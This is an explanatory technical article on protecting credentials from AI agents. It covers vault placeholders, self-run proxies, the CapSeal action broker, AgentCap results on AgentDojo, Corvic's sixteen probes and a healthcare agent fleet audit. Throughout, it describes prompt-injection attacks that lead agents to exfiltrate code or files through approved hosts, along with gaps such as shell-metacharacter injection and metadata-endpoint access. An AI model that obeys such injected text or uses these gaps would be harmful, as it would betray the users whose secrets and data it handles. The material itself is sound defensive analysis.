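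Deleting a credential from a vault does not revoke it, because the vault holds only a copy and GitHub controls whether the token works. OpenAI states that deletion leaves the original token valid, and Anthropic's guide does not mention revocation at the provider. An owner who suspects theft should revoke the token at GitHub before cleaning up the vault. Anthropic also lets the owner archive a credential, which erases the secret but keeps its record. Archiving is better than deletion if the owner may need to investigate later.

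### Why a placeholder cannot sign a request

The GitHub example works because `curl` puts the token into the request unchanged. Many services use signatures instead, so the secret never appears in the request.

Let *k* be the secret key and *m* the content of the request. The client computes a signature *s* = HMAC(*k*, *m*). HMAC is a standard function that combines a key and a message into a short code that is infeasible to produce without the key. The client sends *m* and *s*. The service also has *k*, so it repeats the calculation and accepts the request if the results match.

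In the sandbox, the client has the placeholder *p* instead of the key *k*, so it sends the message *m* and HMAC(*p*, *m*). The request contains neither *p* nor *k*, so the proxy has nothing to replace. The service computes HMAC(*k*, *m*), gets a different code and rejects the request.

This is a serious limitation for infrastructure work because AWS's command-line tool signs most requests with SigV4, AWS's standard signing method, which follows this pattern with some extra steps. A proxy could in principle calculate the signature itself, but it would have to implement each service's signing method instead of replacing text. OpenAI advises developers to keep such a credential in their own application and give the agent a tool that performs the operation.

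Docker, which makes container software, can keep SSH keys out of its sandboxes. Engineers use these keys to log in to servers and sign commits. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how a sandbox can forward requests to an SSH agent, a program that holds private keys and is unrelated to AI agents. Code in the sandbox sends data to the SSH agent and gets back a signature, but it cannot copy the key. It can still request any number of signatures while the connection is open.

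Placeholders fail in some simpler cases too. A program may check the format of its key when it starts and reject the placeholder. HTTP Basic authentication encodes the username and password together before sending them, so a proxy that searches for the exact placeholder will not find it. PostgreSQL connections use their own protocol instead of HTTPS, so neither vault could have supplied the database password in the earlier migration example.

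### Proxies that a company runs itself

Many companies run their agents inside a private network, where OpenAI's vaults do not supply environment variables. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends that these companies route requests through a credential broker. Docker and Infisical, which sells a secret store, both offer proxies for this purpose.

Docker's proxy runs on the developer's computer, outside the sandbox. When the agent sends a request to a supported service, the proxy overwrites the authentication header, whatever it contains, instead of looking for a placeholder. This should also block an attack in which a prompt injection supplies the attacker's own API key so that the agent uploads files to the attacker's account. Docker's proxy would replace that key with the developer's, whereas a proxy that only substitutes placeholders would leave it in the header.

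Infisical puts its proxy on a separate machine. Its *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* argues that two containers on one machine are not separate enough, because they share an operating-system kernel and a single kernel flaw could expose the broker's secrets. Infisical sells the alternative, but its technical point is correct.

One Infisical proxy can serve many agents, so it has to identify the agent behind each request. According to Infisical's *Standalone Agent Proxy*, each agent has its own identity and sends a short-lived token with every request. An administrator gives that identity the Proxy permission for particular services, which lets the agent use those services' secrets but not read them. Every 60 seconds, the proxy rechecks the permissions of active agents and drops the credentials of any agent that has lost access.

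Infisical also addresses the main weakness of the AWS wrapper, which is that the agent's own account can often fetch the secret directly. Infisical's command for launching an agent behind the proxy does not start the agent if the agent's identity can already read a secret that the proxy would supply, unless the administrator overrides this check.

The proxy leaves some traffic uncontrolled. By default, it forwards requests to hosts it does not recognise, without adding credentials. Programs find the proxy through environment variables, and a program that ignores those variables connects directly. Such a program gets no secret from the proxy, but it can still send out other data, so the company also needs a firewall that blocks direct connections. Pluto Security could not get around the proxy in Anthropic's hosted sandbox, because the network blocked every direct connection it tried.

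A self-run proxy may also let an agent start work without a credential it needs. If nobody has approved a credential for an unattended Docker sandbox, the sandbox starts anyway and Docker prints a warning. If Infisical's proxy lacks permission to read a secret, it forwards the agent's request without the credential, and the service will usually reject it. Both designs protect the secret but leave the agent to decide how to handle the failure.

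### What an approved host still allows

Host binding controls which server receives the token, but that server still allows everything the token permits. If a GitHub token can read private repositories and write comments, a prompt injection could have the agent read private code and post it as a comment in the attacker's public repository. Both requests go to the approved host, `api.github.com`, with a valid token, so the proxy's host check blocks neither.

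Hiding the user's credentials does not stop an attack that uses the attacker's own. Anthropic describes a disclosed flaw in another of its products, Claude Cowork, in which a malicious file got the agent to upload the user's files to an approved domain with the attacker's key. The network check allowed the upload because the domain was approved. Anthropic concluded that approving a domain is a "capability grant", since it makes every function at that domain available, including functions that serve other people's accounts. It fixed the flaw with a proxy that accepts only requests with the session's own token.

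Neither company's host list accepts paths, so a developer cannot approve GitHub's issue pages and exclude its repository settings. Some other products can restrict requests by type. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting for its Codex coding agent that allows only request methods meant for reading, and NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* shows a proxy that allows reads from `api.github.com` but denies writes. With either vault alone, a developer has to use the token's scope to limit what the agent can do on an approved host. That is a strong reason to keep scopes narrow, despite Anthropic's doubts about relying on them.

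The agent can also read any secret that a service returns, because Anthropic's substitution applies only to outgoing requests. This happens in ordinary use when a program exchanges a long-term secret for a temporary session token. The proxy inserts the long-term secret into the request, but the session token comes back to the sandbox in plain text. Anthropic advises developers to make the exchange themselves and store the resulting token in the vault.

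A service can also return the secret the proxy inserted, as in the earlier example of error messages that repeat request headers. OpenAI's *Shell*, which documents an earlier version of OpenAI's placeholders, contains an example that sends a dummy secret to `httpbin.org/headers`, a test page that returns whatever headers it receives. The model is then asked to report what it found. OpenAI says secrets do not appear in the text the model receives, but it doesn't describe any step that would remove them from a response.

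After Docker's proxy inserts a custom secret into a request, it searches the response for that secret, including some common encodings of it, and masks any match before the sandbox receives the data. It also refuses partial responses, presumably because a fragment could contain only part of the secret and escape the search. Docker acknowledges that this filtering cannot guarantee secrecy. It does not cover WebSocket connections, which stay open for continuous messages, and it can miss a secret that the service has split across several fields. The proxy also searches only for the secret it inserted, so a newly created API key would pass through unmasked.

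## CapSeal: a broker that carries out approved actions

Host lists still let an agent do anything its token permits on an approved host. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) also restricts which actions the agent can take. Its research prototype, from April 2026, puts a broker on the agent's machine that holds the credentials and makes the requests itself.

The agent asks the broker for permission to perform one narrow kind of action, such as sending a certain type of request to a certain address. If the broker approves, it returns a handle, which is a short identifier for that permission. The agent submits the handle each time it requests the action. Unlike a placeholder, which stands for a key, a handle stands for one permitted kind of action. It works only in the session and on the connection for which the broker issued it.

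### From registration to audit proof

An adapter presents the broker's operations to the agent as ordinary MCP tools. A request goes through six stages:

1. Registration opens a session over a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on one machine. The operating system tells the broker which process is at the other end, so a program cannot pose as another.
2. In the capability request, the agent states its intent, names the secret and proposes a scope, such as one host and one path.
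3. The policy engine grants the request, refuses it or demands further approval.
4. At invocation, the agent submits the handle with the details of this particular call.
5. The broker checks the call against the scope, adds the credential, carries out the action and returns the output with credentials removed.
6. The broker can export an audit proof, evidence that its record of the action belongs to an unaltered log.

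The agent proposes its own scope, so a prompt injection could make it request a capability that covers the attacker's server. Only the policy engine's rules would prevent this. The stated intent helps little, because the model writes it and can describe a theft as routine maintenance. Jin and colleagues include two capability requests but no policy, so a company that adopts the design has to work out the most important rules for itself.

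The broker also guards against replay, in which an attacker records a valid call and sends it again. Each call carries a rising sequence number, a random value that the broker accepts only once, and a timestamp. A handle has an expiry time and a maximum number of uses, and the broker can revoke it immediately.

### An HTTP request

The paper's HTTP example is a call to a language-model service that needs the secret `OPENAI_API_KEY`. The agent requests a capability to send `POST` requests to the host `api.example.com` at the path `/v1/chat/completions`. The body must match a schema, which lists the fields a JSON message may contain and their types. The broker checks the method, host and path, then the size of the body and the headers, and then the schema.

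Suppose a prompt injection makes the agent change the request after the broker has issued the handle:

| Change | Check that rejects it |
|---|---|
| `GET` instead of `POST` | Method |
| `collector.example` as the host | Host |
| `/v1/files` as the path | Path |
| The attacker's own key in an `Authorization` header | Header rules |
| An extra field that the schema does not list | Body schema |
| Customer data in the text of a permitted message | None |

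The header rule would also block an attack like the one on Claude Cowork, which relied on the attacker's own key.

No check catches the customer data, because CapSeal's schema language cannot limit what a free-text string contains. Carion (2020) deliberately made this language, JSON Type Definition, no more expressive than the type systems of mainstream programming languages. A schema can require a number, a string or a value from a fixed list, and by default it rejects fields it does not mention. An administrator can therefore control a field with a few legitimate values, such as a server region, much more tightly than a chat message or a comment.

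In the earlier GitHub example, the agent read private code and posted it as a comment in the attacker's public repository. A capability whose path covers only comments in the company's own repository would stop that request. But if the company's repository is also public, the agent could post the private code there, and the request would pass every check.

### An SSH command

SSH needs stricter treatment because a login normally gives access to a shell, which accepts any command. Docker's sandboxes allow SSH agent forwarding, but CapSeal forbids it because it would let the AI agent log in for any purpose. Instead, the broker logs in, runs one command and returns a limited amount of output.

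For example, an administrator might let an agent check which services are running on a database server. The capability permits the user `deploy` on `db1.internal` to run `systemctl status` with one further argument. It also pins the server's host key, the key with which an SSH server proves its identity. The broker would then treat these requests as follows:

- `systemctl status postgresql` passes.
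- `systemctl stop postgresql` fails the command template.
- `systemctl status postgresql nginx` has too many arguments.
- The approved command on `db2.internal` fails the host check.

The pinned key protects against an attacker who alters the network's address records so that `db1.internal` points to a different machine. The host name, user and command all still match, but the machine presents the wrong host key, so the broker refuses to continue.

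A command template can let through commands it was not meant to allow, because SSH sends each command to the server as one line of text, which a shell there interprets. The argument `postgresql;reboot` contains no spaces, so a simple check would count it as one argument, but the shell would run `reboot` as a second command. Jin and colleagues do not discuss this case. A safe broker has to reject or escape the semicolon and other characters that have a special meaning to the shell.

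The SSH request in the paper is also too loosely specified to copy. Its command prefix, `ssh -i`, starts an SSH client with a chosen key file but doesn't limit what runs on the server. Its pinned key, `ssh-ed25519`, is only the name of a common key type. Both may be abbreviations, but a real capability would need the full command and the full key.

### The audit chain

Anyone who can edit an ordinary log file can delete the line that records a theft. CapSeal makes such changes detectable by linking its records with hashes. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short code, and in practice nobody can find a different text with the same code. In the usual construction, if *r*ᵢ is record number *i*, the log stores

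*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ).

If someone alters record 5, *h*₅ and every later hash no longer match. An auditor who saved *h*₁₀₀ last week can recompute the chain and detect the change. CapSeal's records describe the request, the policy decision and the response without including the credential.

The chain is less useful against an intruder who controls the broker, because they can change a record and recompute every later hash. The auditor would notice only if a hash had been saved elsewhere or the broker had signed the records with a key the intruder could not use. CapSeal makes signing optional, and the prototype does not publish its hashes to an outside log. A company using this design should regularly copy the latest hash to a machine the broker cannot change.

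### What the evaluation measured

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baselines, B1 and B2. They say only that both give the agent direct access to the secret. For each protocol, scripts ran a legitimate task, a prompt asking for the credential, and a prompt asking for an action outside the permitted scope.

| Outcome | B1 | B2 | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP key leaked | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
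| SSH key leaked | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unauthorised use, HTTP and SSH | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Legitimate task completed, HTTP and SSH | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Only the HTTP leak test separates CapSeal from the baselines: both baselines revealed the key every time, and CapSeal never did. The baselines' leak rate of exactly 1.000 probably reflects the script more than how often a real model would reveal the key, but the test confirms that the prototype keeps the key out of the agent's output in this scenario. No system leaked in the SSH test, so that result is not evidence that CapSeal made a difference.

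The test of unauthorised use has the same problem. The baselines held the credential and had no broker to restrict them, but none of their unauthorised actions succeeded either, and the paper does not explain what stopped them. The test therefore does not show that CapSeal prevents misuse. This is an important gap because restricting individual actions is CapSeal's main advantage over a proxy that checks only the host.

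The paper gives a 95% interval of 0 to 0.037 for the rate of unauthorised use, from which one can work out the approximate number of trials, *n*. The authors used the Wilson method, which keeps every true rate *p* that lies within *z* = 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. With an observed rate of zero, the upper limit satisfies

*p* = *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives *p* = *z*²/(*n* + *z*²).

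Setting *p* = 0.037 and *z*² = 3.84 gives *n* + 3.84 ≈ 103.8, or about 100 trials for each combination of system and scenario. Even if the trials were independent, a true failure rate of 3.7% would be compatible with seeing no failures. The trials also repeated fixed prompts, so the interval does not cover an attacker who tries a different prompt.

CapSeal adds very little delay. Over 500 trials for each protocol, it raised the median time by 0.149 milliseconds for HTTP and 0.208 milliseconds for SSH. All the targets were local, so the figures exclude network travel time. The SSH trials reused an open connection, so they also exclude key exchange and authentication. The measurements involved no live model or human approval, either of which would take far longer than the broker's checks.

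### Tests in which the unprotected agent fails

To show that a broker prevents misuse, researchers need an attack that succeeds without one. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) tested a related design that checks each tool call outside the model. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 attacked tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. Without protection, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 carried out the attacker's action in 33.23% of the tasks. With AgentCap, the rate fell to zero. For the older GPT-4o, it fell from 45.63% to 5.09%.

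Unlike CapSeal, AgentCap also checks where important arguments came from. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill and a malicious document supplies a different recipient, the payment would still satisfy a schema. AgentCap rejects it because the recipient appears only in untrusted text. The check depends on the administrator marking the right arguments and sources. Some attacks that still worked against GPT-4o used arguments the policy did not cover.

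These results are much better evidence for action-level restriction than CapSeal's own, though each setting was run only once. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao froze their policies before the test, but they wrote them using the benchmark's tool descriptions and user tasks, and an administrator seldom knows an agent's future tasks so exactly.

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) measured what an attacker could do with a compromised sub-agent, an agent that does part of another agent's task. The sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions in a simulated environment with a shared bearer token, but only 1.5 on average with their broker. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells such a product, and the result largely follows from the set-up, since they gave the unprotected system no limits. The result also does not measure how much harm the remaining actions could do.

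### What has to be trustworthy

CapSeal's guarantees hold only if the broker, policy engine, secret store and log work correctly, and the operating system keeps processes apart and identifies them accurately. The threat model excludes an attacker with administrator or kernel access, who could read the secrets in the broker's memory or replace the broker. As with the AWS wrapper, a company should therefore run the broker under a separate account and deny the agent administrator rights.

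CapSeal also uses one component to decide on requests and to handle secrets. *CB4A* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, the internet standards organisation, says the component that approves a request must never handle credentials. This is sensible because that component has to process text from an untrusted agent, and an attacker who exploits a bug in it would not find any keys there.

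A company that rents a broker must also trust its operator. *Operator-Blind Secret Mediation for AI Agents* (2026), a follow-up to CapSeal, tries to remove this requirement with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A small gateway that the customer trusts works with an operator that stores only the encrypted master secret. In the prototype, each request took about 9 seconds, roughly 17 million times longer than the same step on unencrypted data. The prototype also used a stand-in for the secure function a real system would need, so it demonstrates the idea but is not yet a usable service.

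### The cost of writing templates

Somebody has to write a template for each action the agent may perform, which is manageable if the agent only restarts a few services and checks a few dashboards. An agent that investigates an outage chooses each command after reading the result of the last one, so nobody can list them all in advance. The agent gets stuck if the templates are too narrow, but broader templates let more attacks through. Jin and colleagues do not measure how much work it takes to write the templates, though they acknowledge that existing workflows based on SSH forwarding would have to change.

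A model can write the rules instead, but the available evidence suggests that this works less well. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with Progent, a system in which the model generates a policy at runtime. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 68.04% of ordinary tasks under Progent and 78.35% under AgentCap's handwritten rules. Progent's rules often allowed only the argument values that the model had predicted. Handwritten rules can also contain mistakes. In one AgentCap policy, two rules conflicted, so no agent could get permission to delete a customer.

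*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) avoids templates by requiring approval of each exact operation. The agent proposes an operation, a person reviews it, and the person's device signs an approval valid for that operation only. A trusted component then checks the signature and uses the secret. If the agent alters the operation, the signature no longer matches. This gives tighter control than a template, but somebody must read every request carefully. The popularity of "don't ask again" in Claude Code suggests that people tire of this quickly. The method also suits an agent that works overnight poorly.

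### Older ways to use a key without releasing it

CapSeal takes its central idea from capability systems, in which a program holds an unforgeable token for each thing it may do. Norman Hardy explained the need for such systems in a 1988 paper about a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory. When a user named the billing file in that directory as the output file, the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy called this a confused deputy, because the program used its own authority for someone else's purpose. In a capability system, the user would have had to supply a token for the billing file, which the user did not have. A prompt injection similarly gets an agent to use its authority for someone else's purpose.

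The other precedent is a key service such as HashiCorp's Vault Transit or AWS's Key Management Service. A program sends data to the service, which returns a signature or encrypted text without releasing the key. A broker built this way could sign the AWS requests that placeholders can't handle. Jin and colleagues point out that these services are built on the assumption that the program making the request is trustworthy.

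In 2012, intruders at Adobe took advantage of that assumption. They broke into a server used to build software and, as The Next Web (2012) reported, asked Adobe's signing service to sign malicious programs through the same protocol as its genuine products. Adobe confirmed that the private key never left its hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys, according to iTnews' *Hackers raid Adobe, compromise certificate to sign malware*. Adobe still had to replace the certificate. US-CERT's *Adobe Releases Security Bulletin About Code Signing Certificate* (2012) announced that the old certificate's revocation would cover all software signed after 10 July. Keeping the key in the device stopped the intruders from signing more programs elsewhere. However, a CapSeal-style template would probably not have blocked their requests to the signing service, which had the same form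 as Adobe's own.

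## Corvic: sixteen tests of credential separation

CapSeal is a research prototype that was run against local targets. In September 2026, researchers at Corvic, a company that connects business data to language models, tested a credential vault already in production. They made requests to outside services through the vault and looked for the credential in places where an agent could read it.

Corvic has a commercial interest in the outcome. Two of the study's five authors are among the three co-founders named in SiliconANGLE's *Corvic emerges from stealth* (2025). Two months before the tests, the company was promoting stronger credential protection as a central part of its new release, according to SiliconANGLE's *Corvic AI launches V5 to turn one-off prompts into repeatable workflows* (2026). The researchers also ran the tests in Corvic's own account. But they did report a connector that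 failed, and that failure is one of the more useful results.

### From a pasted key to an unauthorised action

The study describes credential exposure as a five-stage chain that starts when someone puts a key in a prompt, an agent's standing instructions or a tool's configuration. The key then becomes ordinary text in a data pipeline. Conversation histories, logs, agent memory, generated code and error messages can retain it. The chain ends with an unauthorised action. A prompt injection can cause this, especially if the agent has more tools or permissions than its task requires.

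A vault breaks this chain near the beginning. If the key never becomes text the agent can read, the agent can't copy it into a log or script. But as with any broker, an attacker can skip to the last stage by getting the agent to misuse access it already has.

In Corvic's design, the agent's code uses an identifier to select a connector, which is a stored configuration for one outside service. A trusted component outside the agent's environment then adds the credential to the request. The identifier works as a secret reference, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI use placeholders that stand in for the key inside the request.

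### Positive and negative controls

The researchers used two connectors, one for GitHub and one for FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They ran 16 probes. Each was a single check, and they set its expected result in advance. Setting it in advance matters because a tester who sees the result first can usually find a reason to call it acceptable.

One probe was a positive control, a request to GitHub that had to authenticate. Others were negative controls, requests to unrelated services that had to arrive without the credential. Both kinds are needed to show that the credential reaches the right service and not the others. A vault that has lost its network connection would pass every negative control, since it sends no credentials. An agent with the real key in an environment variable would pass the positive control, even though it could also print the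 key.

A positive control also has to use a request that fails without a credential. Anyone can download a public file from GitHub, so that request would succeed whether or not the vault worked. Requesting the token owner's account details, as in the earlier `curl` example, is a better choice.

### What the probes found

All 16 probes met their security expectations:

| Where the researchers looked | Result |
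|---|---|
| GitHub's API, through its connector | The request authenticated |
| Environment variables of the agent's process | No credential |
| Selected locations in the file system | No credential |
| Request headers visible to the calling code | No credential |
| Three outside echo services | No credential received |
| Two unrelated APIs | No credential received |
| Two cloud metadata endpoints | Unreachable |

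The probes of environment variables and files cover the simplest attack, in which a prompt injection makes the agent print everything it can find. Their reliability depends on how the researchers recognised a credential. Many GitHub tokens begin with a distinctive prefix that is easy to search for, but a FRED key is just 32 lower-case letters and digits, so a search for known prefixes could miss it. A tester can avoid this problem by storing a dummy key in the vault and searching for its exact value.

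The echo services complement the header check. The calling code can list only the headers it created itself, and the vault adds the credential later, so the credential's absence from that list doesn't show that it wasn't sent. An echo service returns the request as it received it, including any credential the vault added. If the vault had attached the GitHub token to every outgoing request, the echo services would have returned the token to the agent.

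This is good evidence of host binding, at least for the hosts in the test. It does not show what happens when an approved service returns the credential, because the vault never sent it to the echo services. To test that, the researchers could have set up a connector for an echo service with a dummy key and checked whether the key came back to the agent.

### Cloud metadata endpoints

A cloud server can usually get credentials from a metadata service, which gives programs information about the server they run on. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* explains that a program can ask this service for the temporary credentials of the server's role. Google Cloud's equivalent returns an access token. An agent that could reach such a service might obtain a credential that nobody had put in the vault, possibly with much wider permissions than any connector has.

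Corvic's researchers could not reach either endpoint from the agent's environment. This is the right outcome, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. A server normally runs in one company's cloud, so at least one of the two endpoints probably did not exist for the machine they tested, and probing it would have failed even without protection. A positive control, such as a request to the same endpoint from a part of the machine that is supposed to have access, would have helped here too.

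The researchers also list only version 1 of the AWS service, which gives a program the credentials after a simple request. According to AWS's *Use the Instance Metadata Service to access instance metadata*, version 2 requires the program to obtain a session token first, and an administrator can make a server accept only version 2. The endpoint was unreachable, which suggests that the network blocked the address itself, and that would stop both versions. But on some servers the service also has an IPv6 address, which a block on the usual address would not cover.

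An agent may also be able to get credentials indirectly. AWS warns that HTTP proxies and similar services can expose a server's credentials when they make requests on someone else's behalf, and a vault that sends requests for an agent is such a service. Even if the agent can't reach the metadata service from its own environment, it may be able to have the vault fetch the address from a machine with a more powerful role. A thorough test would therefore send the metadata request through the vault as well as directly.

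### The connector that failed

The FRED connector kept its key secret but could not retrieve any data. Corvic's vault sent the key in a request header, while the service expected it as a query parameter, part of the web address after the question mark. A valid request to version 1 of FRED's interface looks like this, with a dummy key:

`https://api.stlouisfed.org/fred/series/search?api_key=abcdefghijklmnopqrstuvwxyz123456&search_text=canada`

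FRED's *Errors* lists error 400 for a request without this parameter, with the message "Variable api_key has not been set." This matches the failure in the study. The mistake is easy to make because version 2 of FRED's interface does require the key in an `Authorization` header. Switching to version 2 might not solve the problem, because FRED intends that version for downloading all the data series in a release at once.

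This was a security success because the agent did not receive the key, but it was a failure for anyone who wanted the data. The researchers conclude that storing credentials centrally does not guarantee that they are configured correctly.

The failure also makes this connector's other results harder to interpret. FRED would return the same error if the vault had sent no key, so the connector has no successful positive control. Only the GitHub results provide evidence that the vault can deliver a credential to one service and withhold it from others.

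An agent that held the key could probably have read the error and fixed the problem in one step by moving the key into the address. With a vault, only someone who can edit the connector can fix it. This is a drawback of use by reference, and it may lead the agent to look for a substitute key, which would restart the chain the vault is supposed to break. A simple precaution is to send one harmless authenticated request whenever an administrator saves a connector, so the administrator finds the mistake before the agent does.

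Correcting the connector would also call for new security tests, because the key would then be in the web address, and web servers, proxies and error messages often record full addresses. If a request timed out and the vault passed the error to the agent unedited, the agent could read the key there, and a check of request headers would not detect the leak.

### Eight threats, before and after

The researchers also rated eight threats, first without the vault and then with it. These two had the highest scores after the vault was in place:

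| Threat | Before | After | What the vault prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-privileged connectors | 20 | 15 | Using the stolen key from another machine | Every action the key permits, through the vault |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 | Getting the agent to reveal the key | Getting the agent to misuse the connector |

An over-privileged connector, which violates the rule of least privilege, keeps the highest score because the vault doesn't change the credential's permissions. The score for indirect prompt injection, meaning hostile text in material the agent reads, falls further because the vault prevents such text from extracting the key, although the model is still just as likely to follow it.

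These scores are the researchers' expert judgements. None of the 16 probes measured how often an attack succeeds, so a fall from 25 to 12 does not mean that the vault halves the risk. Scores of this kind usually come from multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. If Corvic's researchers used this method, both ratings must have dropped from 5, one to 3 and the other to 4. A lower likelihood makes sense if the threat is theft of the key, but is hard to justify if the threat includes any harmful action the agent takes on an attacker's instructions.

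The two threats are also connected, since a prompt injection can do more harm when the connector has more permissions. A score of 12 for prompt injection seems too low for an agent whose connector can delete production servers, and may be too high for an agent that can only read public data.

The researchers say the most valuable extension of their work would be to run an established prompt injection benchmark against an agent that uses the vault. The benchmarks they cite include AgentDojo, which the AgentCap researchers used. Such a test would measure the remaining risk if it counted harmful actions separately from leaked keys.

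### What sixteen probes can support

The researchers chose the 16 probes to cover different parts of the system, so the results can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Even if the probes had been random, independent trials of the same attack, the formula applied earlier to CapSeal would only give an upper limit of 3.84/(16 + 3.84), or about 19%, for the true failure rate. The researchers call the study small and purposive, and describe it as a functional evaluation and not a certification.

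A few probes can still be informative because a vault is ordinary software and, unlike a model, tends to behave consistently. If it withholds a token from an unapproved host once, it will probably do so again under the same configuration, so trying a different route would add more than repeating the probe a thousand times. The study therefore supports the narrow but useful claim that, by its maker's own account, one product completed an authenticated request on 27 September 2026 without exposing the credential anywhere the researchers checked.

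Several routes remain untested, and some of them are where a vault could easily go wrong:

- **Redirects.** An approved service may respond by directing the client to another address. If the vault follows the redirect without checking the new host, it could send the credential to a server that nobody approved.
- **Token refresh.** When the vault renews an expired access token, it must keep the service's response away from the agent, because the response contains the new token.
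- **Policy refusals.** All the requests to outside services were read-only. The researchers did not ask for a forbidden action, such as deleting a repository, to see whether the vault would refuse it.
- **Separation between customers.** One customer's agent should get nothing by naming another customer's connector, but a test within a single account cannot confirm this.
- **Rotation.** The researchers did not measure how long the vault keeps using an old credential after the owner replaces it.
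- **Audit completeness.** They also did not check whether the vault's audit log contains every use of a credential, including failures. The FRED request would have been a convenient test, since an administrator would need the log to work out why it failed.

The researchers propose an independent penetration test, in which outside specialists try to break into the system. This would help with the conflict of interest and with the limits of a fixed list of probes, which covers only the routes Corvic's staff thought of. They may have thought of the same routes when they built the vault. The vault also deserves such a test because it holds many customers' keys in one place. The study cites Hugging Face's 2024 disclosure of an incident involving its users' stored secrets, among other cases.

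## A healthcare agent fleet: separate credentials for each role

Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes a healthcare technology company that must decide which of its nine production AI agents may use which credential. Corvic's researchers did not face this decision because they tested a single account. The company's agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for long-running agents, with Claude as the model. Each has its own virtual machine on Google Cloud, shell access, and credentials for services such as GitHub, Slack and the project tracker Linear. Maiti designed the protections the paper describes, so its claims about them are not independent.

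### Where the audit found credentials

On 11 March 2026, an audit agent called Tony logged in to the machines and searched their shell settings, command histories and configuration files. Three of the nine had findings above low severity:

| Machine | Finding | Severity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galadriel | 12 credentials in `.bashrc` | High | Fixed |
| Galadriel | `openclaw.json` readable by every account | High | Fixed |
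| Boromir | `openclaw.json` readable by every account | High | Fixed |
| Gandalf | AWS key in `.bashrc` | High | Fixed |
| Gandalf | `.env` files scattered around the workspace | Medium | Open |
| Boromir | `.env` file with tokens in the workspace | Medium | Open |

The shell runs `.bashrc` when it starts, so a key exported there becomes an environment variable that the agent's commands can print. Galadriel's 12 keys included a GitHub token and AWS credentials. OpenClaw keeps an agent's stored credentials in `openclaw.json`.

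Automated procedures fixed the four high-severity findings the same day by removing the keys from `.bashrc` and restricting the configuration files to their owner. Other accounts on the machine can no longer read those files, but an agent's commands normally run under the owner's account, so a prompt injection could still make the agent print its own `openclaw.json`. The six machines without serious findings have the same weakness, because even the most hardened version of the virtual machine stores credentials in a `.env` file. The procedures also saved backups of the `.bashrc` files, and Maiti does not mention rotating the keys, so the backups may contain working credentials.

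Tony also poses a risk because it may put secrets in its own context window when it opens files to look for them. Maiti does not say whether a script masks the values first. Tony can log in to every machine in the fleet, and Maiti calls it the highest-value target. He suggests replacing it with an ordinary scanner or separating the searching from the repairs. The scanner seems the better choice, since it can find a key without sending anything to a model provider.

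### A proxy beside each agent

Maiti's design moves the credentials into a sidecar, a second container that runs next to the agent's. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on many machines, starts and stops the two together as a unit called a pod. To call Claude, the agent sends a request to `localhost:8443/v1/messages`, an address inside the pod. The sidecar adds the API key, forwards the request to `api.anthropic.com` and returns the response. It can also limit the rate, size and destination of requests.

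Unlike a proxy for placeholders, the sidecar does not have to impersonate Anthropic's server with its own certificate, because the agent's software sends requests directly to the sidecar. However, somebody has to configure each program to use the local address.

Maiti also runs the pods under gVisor, which places an extra kernel between a container and the host machine. But all the containers in a pod share one gVisor sandbox and kernel, so gVisor does more to protect the host from the agent than to protect the sidecar from it.

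In the abstract, Maiti says that the company deployed this architecture and that the paper gives results from 90 days. But Maiti later calls the Kubernetes version, including its sidecars, the "current migration target", and the dated milestones cover only the 36 days from 3 February to 11 March. The results concern the virtual machines that the company plans to replace. Maiti's claim that the sidecar "eliminates the entire class" of exposed credentials is a prediction from the design. It is reasonable for keys in `.bashrc`, but Maiti reports no measurements of a sidecar in use.

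### Hidden credentials can still be shared

According to Maiti, each agent's sidecar "holds all credentials", including Anthropic keys, GitHub tokens, Linear tokens and Google Cloud keys. Maiti does not specify whether this means all the credentials that one agent needs or all the credentials in the fleet.

The difference matters because hiding a credential doesn't limit what an agent can do with it. If all nine sidecars held the same credentials, an agent whose job is to send Slack messages could follow a prompt injection and ask its sidecar to change code on GitHub, even though the GitHub token would stay secret.

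The design's network rules would prevent that request. Pods for research and development agents can reach Anthropic, GitHub and Linear, while pods for operations agents can reach Anthropic, Slack and Telegram. The rules apply to the whole pod, so an operations agent could not contact GitHub even through a sidecar with a GitHub token. But like host lists, these rules do not restrict actions on an approved host, so any agent that can reach GitHub has all the permissions of its sidecar's token.

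The list for security audit agents also includes Google Cloud's metadata endpoint, so an audit agent could probably get an access token from it without using its sidecar.

### How a platform enforces a role

To give each agent its own permissions, a secret store has to know which agent is asking. The administrator could give every agent a password for the store, but then each agent would have another secret to protect. Workload identity avoids this, because the platform that starts a program vouches for it. HashiCorp's *Kubernetes auth method* explains how this works with Vault, the company's secret store. For a monitoring agent with a sidecar, the steps would be:

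1. An administrator assigns the agent's pod a service account, which is a Kubernetes identity for software.
2. Kubernetes puts a signed token in the pod that names the account.
3. The sidecar sends this token to Vault and asks for the monitoring role.
4. Vault asks Kubernetes whether the token is valid and checks that the role accepts this account.
5. Vault returns a token of its own, which carries the role's policies.
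6. The sidecar uses the Vault token to request a secret, and Vault issues or refuses it according to those policies.

The monitoring agent cannot obtain the backup role by claiming to be the backup agent, because Kubernetes supplies each agent's identity. But that identity shows only which workload sent a request. An agent following a prompt injection still has its genuine identity, so Vault will issue every credential its role allows.

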